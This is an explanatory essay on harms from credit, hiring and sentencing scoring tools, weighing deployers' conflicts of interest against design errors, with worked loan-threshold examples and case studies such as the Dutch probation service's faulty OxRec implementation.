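# Conflict of interest and misalignment in credit, hiring and sentencing tools

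## Who is involved when a tool judges a person, and in what two ways can it harm them?

Credit, hiring and sentencing tools are computer programs that turn facts about a person into a score, which an institution uses to make a decision about them. A lender's tool estimates how likely an applicant is to fall behind on a loan. An employer's tool ranks job seekers by how well they are likely to do the work, and a court's tool estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. *Risk, Data, Alignment* (Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi, 2026) traces scoring in lending to the late 1800s, when it meant sorting borrowers by moral character and financial standing, and places the turn to statistical risk in the 1950s.

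A person can lose a loan, a job or their liberty because of a score. The institution may get what it wants in a way that harms the person, or the program may do something its designers never intended. Telling these two kinds of harm apart requires some knowledge of who makes which choice. A single loan application illustrates most of these choices.

### The parties to a loan application

Suppose Ruth asks a bank for a $5,000 loan, and the bank runs her details through a scoring tool it licenses from a software company. The software company is the developer, or vendor, because it designed and built the tool. The bank is the deployer, because it uses the tool to make its decisions. Ruth is the affected party. She did not choose the tool and does not use it, and she may not know it exists. In hiring, the deployer is the employer and the affected party is the job seeker; in sentencing, they are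 the court and the defendant.

One organisation can fill two of these roles. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, reports in its examiners' manual *Scoring and Modeling* (2024, text dated March 2007) that some banks have their own staff build scoring models and others buy them. Vendors sometimes refuse to share key formulas, assumptions or code, so a bank may rely on a tool it cannot fully inspect.

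The European Union's AI Act similarly distinguishes the "provider", who develops a system or has it developed, from the "deployer", who uses it under its own authority, in the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. None of the 68 definitions is for affected persons, a phrase that appears there only in the definition of "AI literacy". However, the Act's preamble, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 13*, notes that a system may affect people other than its deployer.

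### From application to decision

Long before Ruth applies, someone has to decide what the tool will predict. The bank wants to know whether she will be a good customer, but no database records that. The developer therefore needs a target variable, an outcome recorded for past customers that the tool can learn to predict for new ones. A target that stands in for something harder to measure is called a proxy.

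Even "default" has several definitions. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) uses the chance of missing a payment as an example measure of creditworthiness. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes a Federal Reserve dataset that records serious delinquency on at least one credit line within a set period. The FDIC manual lists payments 90 days or more overdue among the usual signs of a "bad" account at banks that lend to customers with good credit. A borrower who falls 95 days behind after an operation, then repays everything with interest, has a "bad" account by that definition, although the bank made money on the loan.

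Proxies in the other two fields can be further from the goal. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, imagine an employer who wants personable sales staff but settles for predicting sales figures, which are easier to monitor. In criminal justice, developers often use arrests as a proxy for crime, though arrests give a racially biased picture of who commits it. If the test data come from the same arrest records as the training data, the tool can look accurate because it predicts arrests well, even if it predicts crime poorly. A larger dataset will not fix this, since it only makes the tool better at predicting arrests.

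Passi and Barocas also watched a company choose a proxy. CarCorp (a pseudonym) sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted car loans. It wanted the dealers to keep buying, so it set out to supply better "leads". Its staff first defined a good lead as a person whom a given dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team tried to predict credit scores instead, and then only whether a person's score was above 500. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that approval became much more likely above that score. For people near the threshold, the model did barely better than chance, and the company halted the project. Each change of target had a practical reason, but none of the targets measured whether the loan would be good for the borrower.

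This sort of improvisation seems to be common. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, 2025) reports interviews with fifteen data scientists about how they choose targets. They worked with whatever data they had, and sometimes swapped one target for another when the first proved too hard to predict. The data scientists worked in education and healthcare, so the finding applies to lenders, employers and courts only by analogy.

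The tool learns from past cases, called training data. The FDIC manual describes a typical sample as at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have behaved, so the modeller guesses, which the industry calls reject inferencing. Where few people have a credit file, lenders use other data. Mwesigwa and colleagues, who studied credit scoring in Nairobi, mention records of mobile-money transfers and phone airtime.

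Software then fits the tool to these cases. In a traditional scorecard, the modeller starts with perhaps hundreds of characteristics and keeps a few, such as past repayment, current debts and time at the present address. A statistical procedure helps assign points to each possible answer. This kind of fitting needs an objective function, the quantity that the procedure makes as small or as large as it can. This is usually some measure of prediction error.

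A developer can also build the institution's priorities into the objective function, for instance by penalising a missed default more heavily than a mistaken refusal. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) examined two applications in which developers weighted errors according to the decision-maker's own trade-offs, and found that this could backfire. The objective function is itself a proxy, as LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, and a model cannot distinguish it from the task it stands for.

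When Ruth applies, the tool adds up her points. Her score depends partly on things outside her control. For example, if another bank hasn't reported her credit card's limit, a scoring model may use her highest past balance as the limit instead. She then appears to be using more of her available credit than she is, and her score drops.

The score by itself mostly ranks her against other people. To turn the ranking into a probability, the bank compares scores with what happened to earlier borrowers. In an example from the FDIC manual, a credit bureau's chart predicts one bad account in 20 at a certain score, but the bank is seeing five in 20. The bank would then need to recalibrate.

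The bank must also choose a threshold, the score at which refusal turns into approval. Some invented numbers show how it might do so. Say the bank earns $400 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $3,600 on one that goes bad. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit is

400 × (1 − *p*) − 3,600 × *p* = 400 − 4,000 × *p*,

which is positive only when *p* is below 10 per cent. Suppose the tool puts Ruth at 12 per cent. Of every 100 applicants like her, 88 would repay, and the bank refuses all 100. Real banks use a longer version of this sum, which may include marketing and customer service costs. What the loan is worth to Ruth does not appear in it. Nor is the threshold fixed, since a bank that wants to grow can lower it and accept more losses. Ruth might then get the loan with exactly the same score.

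Finally, an official may override the result by approving someone below the threshold or refusing someone above it. The FDIC manual advises caution, because a bank that overrides its tool often enough effectively has no threshold. The official's aims may also differ from the bank's. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023), a paper on steering human decision-makers with algorithms, gives the example of a loan manager who is biased against certain groups while the firm's algorithm aims at profit. But discretion can also help Ruth. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* notes that an applicant can tell a loan officer about an error in her credit file, while an automated process may not give her that chance.

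### Who is working for whom

Economists call someone who delegates a task a principal, and whoever carries it out an agent. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, apply these terms to AI systems, where the principal has to work out what it wants, convey that to the system and get the system to act on it, and any of these steps can fail. The agent also needs some freedom of action to be useful, and that freedom allows a mismatch between its goals and the principal's to cause harm.

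In Ruth's case, the bank is a principal because it delegates the design of the tool to the vendor, the scoring to the tool and the final check to a loan officer. Ruth is normally neither a principal nor an agent, and nobody in the chain works for her. The bank can move the threshold or find another vendor if the tool serves it badly, but Ruth can do little more than complain or try another lender if the tool treats her badly. Korinek and Balwit would call unfair discrimination against her an externality, meaning an uncompensated harm to someone who never agreed to bear it.

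The word "normally" leaves room for odd cases. A court acts in the name of a public that includes the defendant, which makes the defendant a very distant principal, though one with no say over the tool. LaCroix goes further and allows anyone a system affects to count as a principal. But if Ruth counts as a principal, a tool that fails her is misaligned almost by definition, whether or not the bank got what it wanted. The narrower usage keeps those two cases separate.

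### Deployer conflict and design misalignment

*Deployer conflict* occurs when the tool does what the deployer wants, against the affected party's interests. For example, a bank might ask for a tool to find customers who will pay late but pay in the end, because late fees make them profitable. The tool identifies them accurately, and the bank steers them towards the card with the highest fees.

*Design misalignment* occurs when the tool optimizes for or produces something its designers did not intend. For example, a bank may want to lend to everyone who will repay, but a clerical error in its training data marks every customer of one closed branch as a defaulter. The tool then rejects reliable applicants from that neighbourhood, and the bank loses business it wanted.

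A refusal letter would look the same in either case. Not every refusal does harm, because a loan that Ruth could not repay would hurt both her and the bank, so their interests partly overlap. The tool can harm her when their interests diverge, or when it serves neither of them.

### The claim and its three parts

Deployers pay for these tools, and often choose what they predict and set the thresholds. Three separate questions are involved in concluding from this that harms from credit, hiring and sentencing tools usually come from deployers' conflicts of interest, and less often from design misalignment. A person could consistently answer yes to one and no to another.

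"Usually" is a claim about frequency, so testing it would require a reasonable sample of harms and a way to establish the cause of each. The result would also depend on whether one counts faulty tools or people harmed. If a vendor's mistake reaches a hundred banks, one faulty tool may lead to many thousands of applicants being wrongly refused.

The frequencies don't show whether "misalignment" is the right word. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists biased rejection of loan applications among its examples of misaligned models. That label is easy to accept if the bank did not want the bias. If the bank wanted it or did not mind, whether the label fits depends on whether alignment is defined by the operator's wishes or by the welfare of everyone affected.

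The two categories may also be impossible to separate. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, argues that outcomes result from several parties' choices interacting, so it may make little sense to trace them to one party's values. Ruth's refusal is a partial example. Nobody set out to turn away the 88 people in 100 who would have repaid, but the bank chose its threshold knowing they would be refused.

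Intentions can also be hard to establish from outside. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses a tool that a healthcare system used to choose patients for extra care. The tool predicted each patient's costs as a stand-in for medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, who cost less than other patients in equally poor health. The usual reading is that the developers picked a bad proxy. But if the healthcare system's real aim was to cut costs, the tool worked as intended and the objection is to that aim. The data, code and patients would be the same in both cases, so an outsider couldn't use them to tell which aim the system had.

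## How can a tool that does what its owner wants harm the people it judges?

A scoring tool can harm people even when it has no technical faults. Suppose a lender's tool is perfectly calibrated, so that of every 100 applicants it gives a 70 per cent chance of repaying, 70 repay. Suppose also that the training data contain no errors and that staff always follow the score. Some applicants will still be harmed, because they and the lender stand to gain and lose different amounts from the same loan.

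### The lender's threshold

Let *r* be the chance that an applicant repays. The lender gains *G* if she repays and loses *L* if she doesn't, so its expected profit is

*r* × *G* − (1 − *r*) × *L*.

The lender makes money on average when this is above zero. Multiplying out and moving *L* to the other side gives *r* × (*L* + *G*) > *L*, so the lender should approve anyone for whom

*r* > *L* / (*L* + *G*).

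The chance of repayment a lender needs depends only on the ratio of *L* to *G*. A lender that loses as much on a bad loan as it earns on a good one can lend to anyone who is more likely than not to repay. Ruth's bank stood to lose $3,600 or gain $400, so it needed a chance of repayment above 0.90, and Ruth's was 0.88.

*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) derives the same rule from a more general starting point, with a separate cost for each combination of decision and outcome. It calls the threshold the lender's break-even point. As in Ruth's case, the threshold does not depend on what the loan is worth to the applicant.

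The applicant can calculate a threshold in the same way from her own gain and loss. Suppose the lender gains $600 if a loan is repaid and loses $2,400 if it isn't, so its threshold is 2,400 / 3,000, or 0.80. The applicant wants the money to repair a van she uses for work. She ends up $1,500 better off if she repays and $2,000 worse off if she defaults, counting late fees and the damage to her credit record. Her threshold is therefore 2,000 / 3,500, or about 0.57. Together, she and the lender gain $2,100 if she repays and lose $4,400 if she defaults, so their joint threshold is 4,400 / 6,500, or about 0.68.

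Applicants with scores between 0.57 and 0.80 would be better off on average with the loan, but the lender refuses them all, even though the tool has not underrated any of them. Between 0.57 and 0.68, the lender would expect to lose more than the applicant would gain, so it is hard to argue that the lender ought to bear the loss. Between 0.68 and 0.80, the applicant would expect to gain more than the lender would lose, so a refusal leaves them worse off combined.

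A tool with perfect foresight would remove this conflict. It would give every applicant a repayment probability of either 0 or 1, and on this loan both the lender and the applicant want to go ahead if it will be repaid and neither does if it will end in default. They disagree only about applicants whose outcome is uncertain, which in practice is nearly everyone. In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) built a risk model from the full set of variables that a large US online lender used. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who repaid, their model rated the defaulter as riskier about two times in three, compared with one in two for guessing.

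### One applicant, two contracts

So far the harm has come from refusals, but a lender can also harm borrowers by approving them on worse terms. Suppose it charges the van owner $400 more in interest and takes collateral worth $1,900, which it may seize if she defaults. The lender then gains $1,000 if she repays or loses $500 if she defaults, so its threshold falls to 500 / 1,500, or 0.33. The borrower gains $1,100 or loses $3,900, so her threshold rises to 3,900 / 5,000, or 0.78. The lender therefore approves everyone whose chance of repaying is between 0.33 and 0.78, and the loan makes each of them worse off on average.

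The joint threshold stays the same because the extra interest and the collateral only pass between borrower and lender. This assumes the collateral is worth the same to both. If a seized van sells at auction for less than it was worth to its owner, the joint threshold rises. For an applicant with a 0.70 chance of repaying, the two contracts compare as follows.

| | Unsecured loan | Dearer loan with collateral |
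|---|---|---|
| Lender's gain or loss | +$600 or −$2,400 | +$1,000 or −$500 |
| Applicant's gain or loss | +$1,500 or −$2,000 | +$1,100 or −$3,900 |
| Lender's threshold | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Applicant's threshold | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Joint threshold | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Lender's expected result at 0.70 | −$300 | +$550 |
| Applicant's expected result at 0.70 | +$450 | −$400 |
| Joint expected result at 0.70 | +$150 | +$150 |
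| Lender's decision | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant and her score are the same in both columns. The lender refuses her a loan worth $450 to her and approves her for one that costs her $400, acting in its own interest both times. Judging this lender by its approval rate would give the wrong answer, because the contract with more approvals also harms more of its customers.

A higher price doesn't necessarily harm the applicant. If the lender charged $500 more for the unsecured loan, it would expect to make $50 on this applicant and she would expect to gain $100, so both would prefer that loan to none. But the lender expects $550 from the collateral loan, so it has little reason to offer the unsecured one unless a competitor does or she would turn the collateral loan down. To turn it down, she would have to know her own chance of repaying, and unlike the lender, she usually doesn't have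 the tool's estimate. If she believes her chance is 0.85, she will expect to gain $350 from the collateral loan.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) describe this gap in general terms in *POTs*, a paper about how people can protect themselves from systems that optimise against them. They write one function for a system's value to its provider and another for its value to people and their surroundings. They argue that much research on fair algorithms assumes a provider who wants to maximise both. The lender in the example maximises only the first, and it could do so while knowing exactly what the loan does to its customers. Kulynych and colleagues add that even a well-meaning provider can do harm if it measures people's interests wrongly, or if every option open to it is bad for them.

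### What a loan does to the borrower later

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, studied how loans might change borrowers' later credit scores. They used a sample of 301,536 US scores from 2003, on a scale from 300 to 850, and data on who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. They assumed that repaying a loan adds 75 points to a borrower's score and that defaulting takes off 150. The threshold formula works for points as well as for dollars, so a borrower's score rises on average only if her chance of repaying is above 150 / 225, or about 0.67.

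They simulated a bank under three policies: maximising profit alone, maximising profit while approving equal shares of Black and white applicants, and maximising profit while approving equal shares of the Black and white applicants who would repay. When a default cost the bank four times what a repaid loan earned, as with the unsecured van loan, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, because the bank had to go so far down the ranking that too many of the extra loans ended in default. Neither of the other policies lowered the average. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, none of the three policies lowered it.

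The self-interested lender's caution kept people out of debts that would have hurt them. But Liu and colleagues prove that profit-maximising lending is harmless in this sense only by assuming that any loan the bank expects to profit from will also raise the borrower's score on average. They justify this by pointing out that a bank loses the amount it lent if the borrower defaults, and earns only the interest if she repays. Collateral undermines that reasoning because it reduces the lender's loss from a default. The lender with a claim on the van has a threshold of 0.33, so it would approve someone with a 0.50 chance of repaying, whose score would fall by an average of 37.5 points.

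The simulation is several years old, uses even older data, and relies on assumed point changes. A refused applicant's score stays the same, so the model doesn't count being refused a useful loan as harm to her, although it can show up as a growing gap between groups. Liu and colleagues also describe a policy in which the bank chooses loans to improve the disadvantaged group's scores and accepts a limited loss of profit. Such a bank would lend more than a profit-maximising one, but would avoid lending to people who were unlikely to benefit.

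Valdrighi and colleagues used a similar model to study what happens to a lender when past customers return. Someone just below the break-even point who gets a loan and repays it becomes a better risk, so the lender may gain from lending slightly below that point. For example, the lender expects to lose $60 on an applicant for the unsecured van loan who has a 0.78 chance of repaying. If repaying raises her chance to 0.83, a second loan is worth $90 to the lender. There is a 0.78 chance of reaching that second loan, so it adds about $70 to the expected return, and the lender expects to gain about $10 over the two loans.

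Some of the refusals that hurt applicants may therefore hurt lenders too. Valdrighi and colleagues ran their model on credit-score data and compared policies after scores had moved in response to the lending. They found that, compared with a policy giving little or no weight to fairness, some fairer policy was better for the lender, the disadvantaged group or both, and worse for neither. Because the comparison covers only the period after scores have moved, it leaves out the fairer policy's losses on the first round of loans. A real lender would have to bear those losses, and a borrower whose record it had improved might take her next loan elsewhere.

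Another of their results concerns institutions that judge a tool by its accuracy, counting mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals. By that measure, a lender can gain when a borrower's finances decline. Someone near the approval threshold is hard to classify, because refusing her will often be a mistake. If she takes a loan and defaults, her score drops and the tool can refuse her with less risk of error, but she is worse off. A lender's tool could therefore become more accurate each year while its customers' finances deteriorate.

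### What borrowers pay

*Consumer-Lending Discrimination in the FinTech Era* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2022) examined how lenders set prices in practice, the question raised by the extra $400 in the van example. It covered US mortgages that the government-sponsored mortgage companies had packaged into securities and others that the Federal Housing Administration (FHA) had insured. Both arrangements shift default risk away from the lender, so the lender has little reason to charge one borrower more than another who is just as risky.

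Bartlett and colleagues found that Latino and Black borrowers nevertheless paid significantly higher interest rates than equally risky borrowers from other groups, particularly in neighbourhoods with a high share of minority residents. They estimated the total cost at more than $450 million a year. They also compared traditional lenders with fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely on algorithms where a traditional lender might have the borrower meet a loan officer. The gap was similar for both on the securitised mortgages. It was smaller at the fintech lenders on FHA loans, both for mortgages issued between 2009 and 2015 and for refinancing in 2018 and 2019. Automation therefore seems to have narrowed the gap on some loans but not others.

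Other economists dispute how much of the gap is an overcharge. Bhutta and Hizmo, in *Do Minorities Pay More for Mortgages?* (2021), studied FHA loans and found that differences in discount points, upfront fees that buy a lower interest rate, offset the differences in rates. A borrower who pays less upfront and more each month does not necessarily get a worse deal.

If some of the gap is real, the cause could be price discrimination rather than prejudice. Price discrimination means charging customers according to what they will accept rather than what they cost to serve. If people in some neighbourhoods have fewer lenders to choose from, or compare fewer offers, an algorithm that sets prices to maximize profit, as the lender intends, will charge them more even if its data contain nothing about ethnicity.

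US courts do not accept this as an excuse. Coots and colleagues explain that creditworthiness is the only business reason courts have recognised for lending disparities between legally protected groups, and that judges have explicitly rejected an appeal to "market forces". At the time they wrote, no court had ruled on algorithmic pricing specifically. The rule covers only gaps between groups, so a lender that overcharged desperate people of every race and both sexes to the same degree would not break it.

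The mortgages in that dispute are now mostly historical evidence. Coots and colleagues had better access to data for their more recent audit, although their main data also predate the newest tools. They obtained repayment records for 79,251 three-year personal loans made in 2019 by a US online platform that approves and prices its loans without human involvement. They tested whether loans to each group were about equally profitable, as they should be if a lender prices risk accurately. A group that brings in more profit has probably paid too much for its level of risk.

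Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7 per cent a year, and loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3 and 8.8 per cent. Loans to women returned 9.1 per cent and loans to men 8.3 per cent. Relative to their risk, women paid too much and Black borrowers paid comparatively little.

Coots and colleagues trace the gaps at least partly to errors in the platform's risk model, which by law may not use race or gender. The model appears to overestimate the risk of women and underestimate that of Black borrowers. The platform withheld its risk scores, so the researchers rebuilt the model from the same variables and looked for signs of the same errors in the real prices. At any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men. The researchers also tested whether some groups might be better at shopping around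 by estimating what would have happened if every approved applicant had taken the first offer, and the gaps remained.

This is partly design misalignment, but the prices the platform meant to charge were not neutral either. It set a target return for each loan that rose with the borrower's estimated risk, so a riskier borrower was meant to cover her own expected losses plus a larger profit margin. Black borrowers were among the groups with the highest average targets. The platform tried to earn more from them but earned less because its model misestimated their risk. It set lower targets for women than for men but earned higher returns from them. The platform's pricing therefore combined a deliberate policy of charging riskier people more with an unintended error that worked in the opposite direction.

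The lower prices may not have helped every Black borrower. A model that underestimates risk will also approve some people who would have been better off without the loan, for the reasons Liu and colleagues set out. The audit does not measure this harm, and it does not test refusals. A lender that turned away minority applicants at random but charged the rest fair prices would pass the audit. The results also come from a single platform, which had to estimate each borrower's race and gender from information such as names.

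### Thresholds for detention

Even in a court, which doesn't profit from defendants, somebody has to decide how much risk is too much. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2026) discusses a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) of decisions about whom to jail before trial. Using algorithmic predictions, the authorities could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent with the same number of people in jail, or jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people with no increase in crime. The gains from better prediction go to the public in the first case and largely to defendants in the second. The authorities choose between these outcomes when they set the threshold, however accurate the tool is.

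Who is detained can depend heavily on whose costs the county counts. Suppose, using invented figures, that detaining a defendant for a month costs the county $3,000, and that the crime it might prevent would cost $50,000. Detention is then worthwhile for anyone with more than a 6 per cent chance of committing the crime. If the month in jail also costs the defendant the equivalent of $20,000 in lost wages, housing and liberty, the threshold should be 46 per cent. A county that ignored the defendant's costs would detain everyone whose risk fell between those thresholds, even if its tool predicted that risk accurately.

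Stevenson and Mayson (2022) tried to value liberty by asking people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even short periods of detention do such grave harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify them, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. Narayanan notes that other methods or assumptions could give a different answer, but the study does at least count the harm to defendants.

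### Why employers might keep tools that don't work

The lender loses money when its tool predicts badly, which suggests that a deployer will at least want a tool that predicts well. Narayanan, a computer scientist, doubts that this holds in hiring. His chapter, dated August 2025 and published in 2026, is about tools that screen job seekers. Some use one-way video interviews, in which candidates answer preset questions on camera and software assesses them. Others use games, including one in which the software measures how long a candidate waits before popping a virtual balloon. Narayanan knows of no vendor that has let outsiders check whether its scores predict job performance.

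He suggests that employers buy such tools because they "simply don't care" whether the tools work, a point he first made with Sayash Kapoor in the book *AI Snake Oil* (2024). Traditional interviews are not very effective either, and for many jobs there may be no good way to tell who will do well beyond checking basic qualifications. An employer therefore loses little by automating, saves a good deal of money, and gets something to point to if a rejected candidate sues. Managers also avoid admitting that they don't know how to choose.

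It could be rational for an employer to use a hiring tool with no predictive value. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people apply for ten jobs and 300 of them would do the work well. The tool would pick three good workers on average. Recruiters, who are only slightly better than chance, would pick 3.6. If the tool costs $2 per applicant and the recruiters cost $20, the employer saves $18,000 by using the tool and hires 0.6 fewer good workers on average. It should keep the tool unless a good worker is worth at least $30,000 more to it than a poor one, which seems unlikely in a low-paid job that people tend to leave within months.

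The harm to applicants is harder to identify than in lending, since the employer fills ten jobs either way. In the example, a strong applicant's chance of a job falls from 1.2 per cent to 1 per cent, and a weak applicant's chance rises slightly. Narayanan thinks the main harm is that the process demeans people, who have to perform for a machine and guess what will get a good result. He points out that employers mostly use these tools for retail and call-centre jobs, and rarely to hire the psychologists and software engineers who build them.

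A useless tool can also be worse than a lottery, because a lottery gives a rejected applicant a fresh chance at the next employer. A tool that marks people down for something irrelevant will tend to mark down the same people each time, so if several employers license it, all of them may reject those people.

The evidence for this account is uneven. There is good reason to suspect that some of the tools don't work. In 2021 the journalists Harlan and Schnuck tested Retorio, a video analysis tool, by digitally altering a recording of a candidate. Adding a bookshelf to the background, or glasses to the candidate's face, led to a much higher score. Narayanan says that the few other independent tests have not inspired confidence either. He cites earlier research on hiring vendors for the claims about cost savings and legal defence, and notes that vendors use bias audits as a selling point. An employer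 could well value such an audit whether or not the tool picks good workers.

Narayanan calls employer indifference a hypothesis, and he cites no internal documents or interviews in which employers admit to it. Employers may instead believe the vendors. In that case they do care about finding good workers and the tool is failing them, which would not be deployer conflict. An employer's response to learning that its tool had no predictive value would help distinguish the two explanations, since an indifferent employer would keep the tool and a misled one would cancel the contract.

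### When automation suits both sides

Automated hiring does not have to set employers against applicants. For *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel ran a field experiment with a recruitment firm that was filling customer service jobs in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters evaluated every interview and made every hiring decision based on it and a standardised test.

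Applicants whom the AI interviewed received 12 per cent more job offers than other applicants, although professional recruiters had expected the AI to do worse. They were also 18 per cent more likely to start a job and 17 per cent more likely to be in it 30 days later. They rated the experience about as highly as other applicants did, and 78 per cent of those who had a choice picked the AI. Transcripts showed that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to the hiring decision, which may explain the better results.

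Both sides seem to have gained here. Employers and most applicants want to avoid a hire who quits within a month, so more information about the match helps them both. The popularity of the AI interview also suggests that applicants don't always find it demeaning to talk to a machine, although these applicants were choosing between two kinds of interview and knew nothing about how a machine might have scored them.

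In the experiment, the AI asked the questions and people judged the answers, so the result doesn't vindicate the tools that Narayanan criticises. It suggests that the effect on applicants depends a good deal on what the employer automates. Using AI to interview more thoroughly gives a strong applicant a better chance to show what she can do. An employer that uses it only to shrink a pile of applications cheaply has much less reason to care whether she gets that chance. Even in the experiment, some of the extra offers may have taken jobs from other applicants, if the firm had a fixed number of vacancies.

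## When does a tool fail the institution that uses it?

The lender who made the van loan got what it wanted, and so would an employer that only wanted a cheap way to shrink a pile of applications. In other documented cases, the institution also lost out because its tool predicted badly or its staff worked towards the wrong target. It got worse advice, worse hires or less profit than it could have had. These cases are the best evidence against the claim that harm usually comes from deployers' conflicts of interest.

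### A risk tool with its formulas swapped

Dutch probation officers advise prosecutors, courts and the prison service about suspects and convicted people. Since 2018 they have used OxRec, the Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool, which researchers at Oxford University developed. The officer answers 13 multiple-choice questions about factors such as age, previous offences, drug use and income, and the tool calculates the chance that the person will reoffend within one year and within two. According to the entry *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)* in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a two-year chance below 30 per cent is low risk, 30 to 49 per cent is medium and anything higher is high. For violent offences, medium risk starts at 10 per cent and high risk at 30.

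The Dutch justice inspectorate, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, reported in *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026) that the probation service had never used OxRec correctly. It found three mistakes in the service's software. One was that the software swapped OxRec's formula for prisoners with its formula for people outside prison, so estimates were too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.

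The software also classed people who had spent less than six months in prison as non-prisoners, but the swap happened to give them the correct formula, the one for prisoners. Finally, someone had entered the weight for drug problems as 0.512 instead of 0.571. In a model of OxRec's type, this multiplies drug users' rate of reoffending by about 1.67 instead of 1.77, so the tool slightly understated their risk.

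Other problems came from moving the tool to a new country. The developers had fitted it to records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, but Dutch officers also use it on suspects whom no court has convicted. Eleven of the 13 questions use different definitions from the Swedish data. For example, Dutch officers count volunteering and looking after children as work. A validation study before the launch found that the tool overestimated risk in the Netherlands, so the developers applied the same downward adjustment to every score, without refitting the weights to Dutch data.

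The study also found that the tool ranked Dutch people less accurately. It rated a reoffender as riskier than a non-reoffender about 68 times in 100, compared with 75 in Sweden. The test was done before the faulty software went into use, so the ratings officers received were probably even less accurate.

The Dutch version also leaves out two original variables. It treats everyone as free of severe mental illness, so it underestimates the risk of people with conditions such as psychosis. The service dropped the other variable, migration background, because the Dutch constitution forbids it to distinguish between people by ethnicity. Removing a variable properly means refitting the whole model, since each weight depends on the others. Instead, the tool gives every person 30.75 per cent of the weight for a migration background, which is the share of the Swedish prisoners who had one.

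### How often the tool was wrong, and who bore the errors

To measure the combined effect, the inspectorate listed every possible combination of answers, about 2.9 million. It then calculated the risk for each one twice, once with the tool as its developers designed it and once with the tool as the service ran it.

| | Any reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Profiles with risk underestimated | 75% | 58% |
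| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |
| Risk category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Risk category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

For reoffending of any kind, about 21 per cent of profiles were put in the wrong category. The inspectorate's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), described this as "approximately a quarter of the recommendations". The simulation doesn't support that wording, because it counts each profile once, whether the profile fits thousands of real suspects or none. Officers used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024, but nobody knows how many of those people were put in the wrong category.

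Even the direction of the errors is less certain than it looks. The swap lowered estimates for prisoners and raised them for others, so if most of the people officers assess are not in prison, overestimates may be more common in practice than in the simulation. Some of the 21 per cent may also come from the service's deliberate choice to leave out migration background, which the comparison counts as a mistake because the "correct" version includes it.

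If the simulation is roughly right, most of the errors made people look safer than the tool's designers intended. The public bore the risk of those errors, especially errors about drug users and people with psychosis. The people assessed may have been spared a harsher sentence, but an officer who underestimates someone's risk may also see less reason to recommend treatment. Suspects and convicted people outside prison were the most likely to suffer from overestimates of their risk.

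It is unclear how much any of this changed the officers' advice. Their final judgement matched the tool's category in 78 per cent of cases, but many officers would have reached the same view without it. Several details suggest that the tool had some influence. Officers saw its result immediately before recording their own judgement, and a training podcast told them that their unaided judgement was as reliable as tossing a coin. Some of the five officers the inspectorate interviewed said that OxRec could settle a doubtful case. The results also reached judges, and 97 published court rulings mention them.

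The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security expressed regret in its *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) and said nobody could now work out whether officers would have given different advice, let alone whether courts would have decided differently. In a written parliamentary exchange the following month, *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21)* (2026), the MP Coenradie asked whether anyone was known to have demonstrably received a heavier punishment because of the algorithms, and State Secretary Van Bruggen answered that there were no known cases. This is weak reassurance, because the ministry had already explained why such a case would be almost impossible to demonstrate.

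According to *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (DutchNews.nl, 2026), the service's director, Jessica Westerik, could not rule out that the errors had led to early releases or longer sentences, but thought it very unlikely.

The swapped formulas are a very clear case of design misalignment. The service wanted accurate estimates, gained nothing from wrong ones, and could have avoided the mistake without giving up anything it valued. It had no routine checks that would have caught the problem, which helps explain why the mistake lasted seven years.

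### The questions about neighbourhood and income

OxRec also asks about a person's income and uses a score for their neighbourhood. The law professor Gijs van Dijck warned in 2020 that the neighbourhood score could amount to indirect ethnic profiling, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain areas.

Seena Fazel, one of the tool's developers, replied later that year in an article with Maas and Legters. They argued that no ethnic variables lay behind the questions and that the neighbourhood score had a minimal effect, changing the estimated probabilities by 0 to 2 per cent on average. The inspectorate used this small effect as an argument against the tool. Under the criteria of the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, an organisation may use a likely proxy for ethnicity only if, among other conditions, it substantially improves the predictions, and it is hard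 to argue that a question that barely affects the predictions does so. Nobody has published a comparison of OxRec with and without the two questions, so the evidence shows a risk of discrimination but not how large it is.

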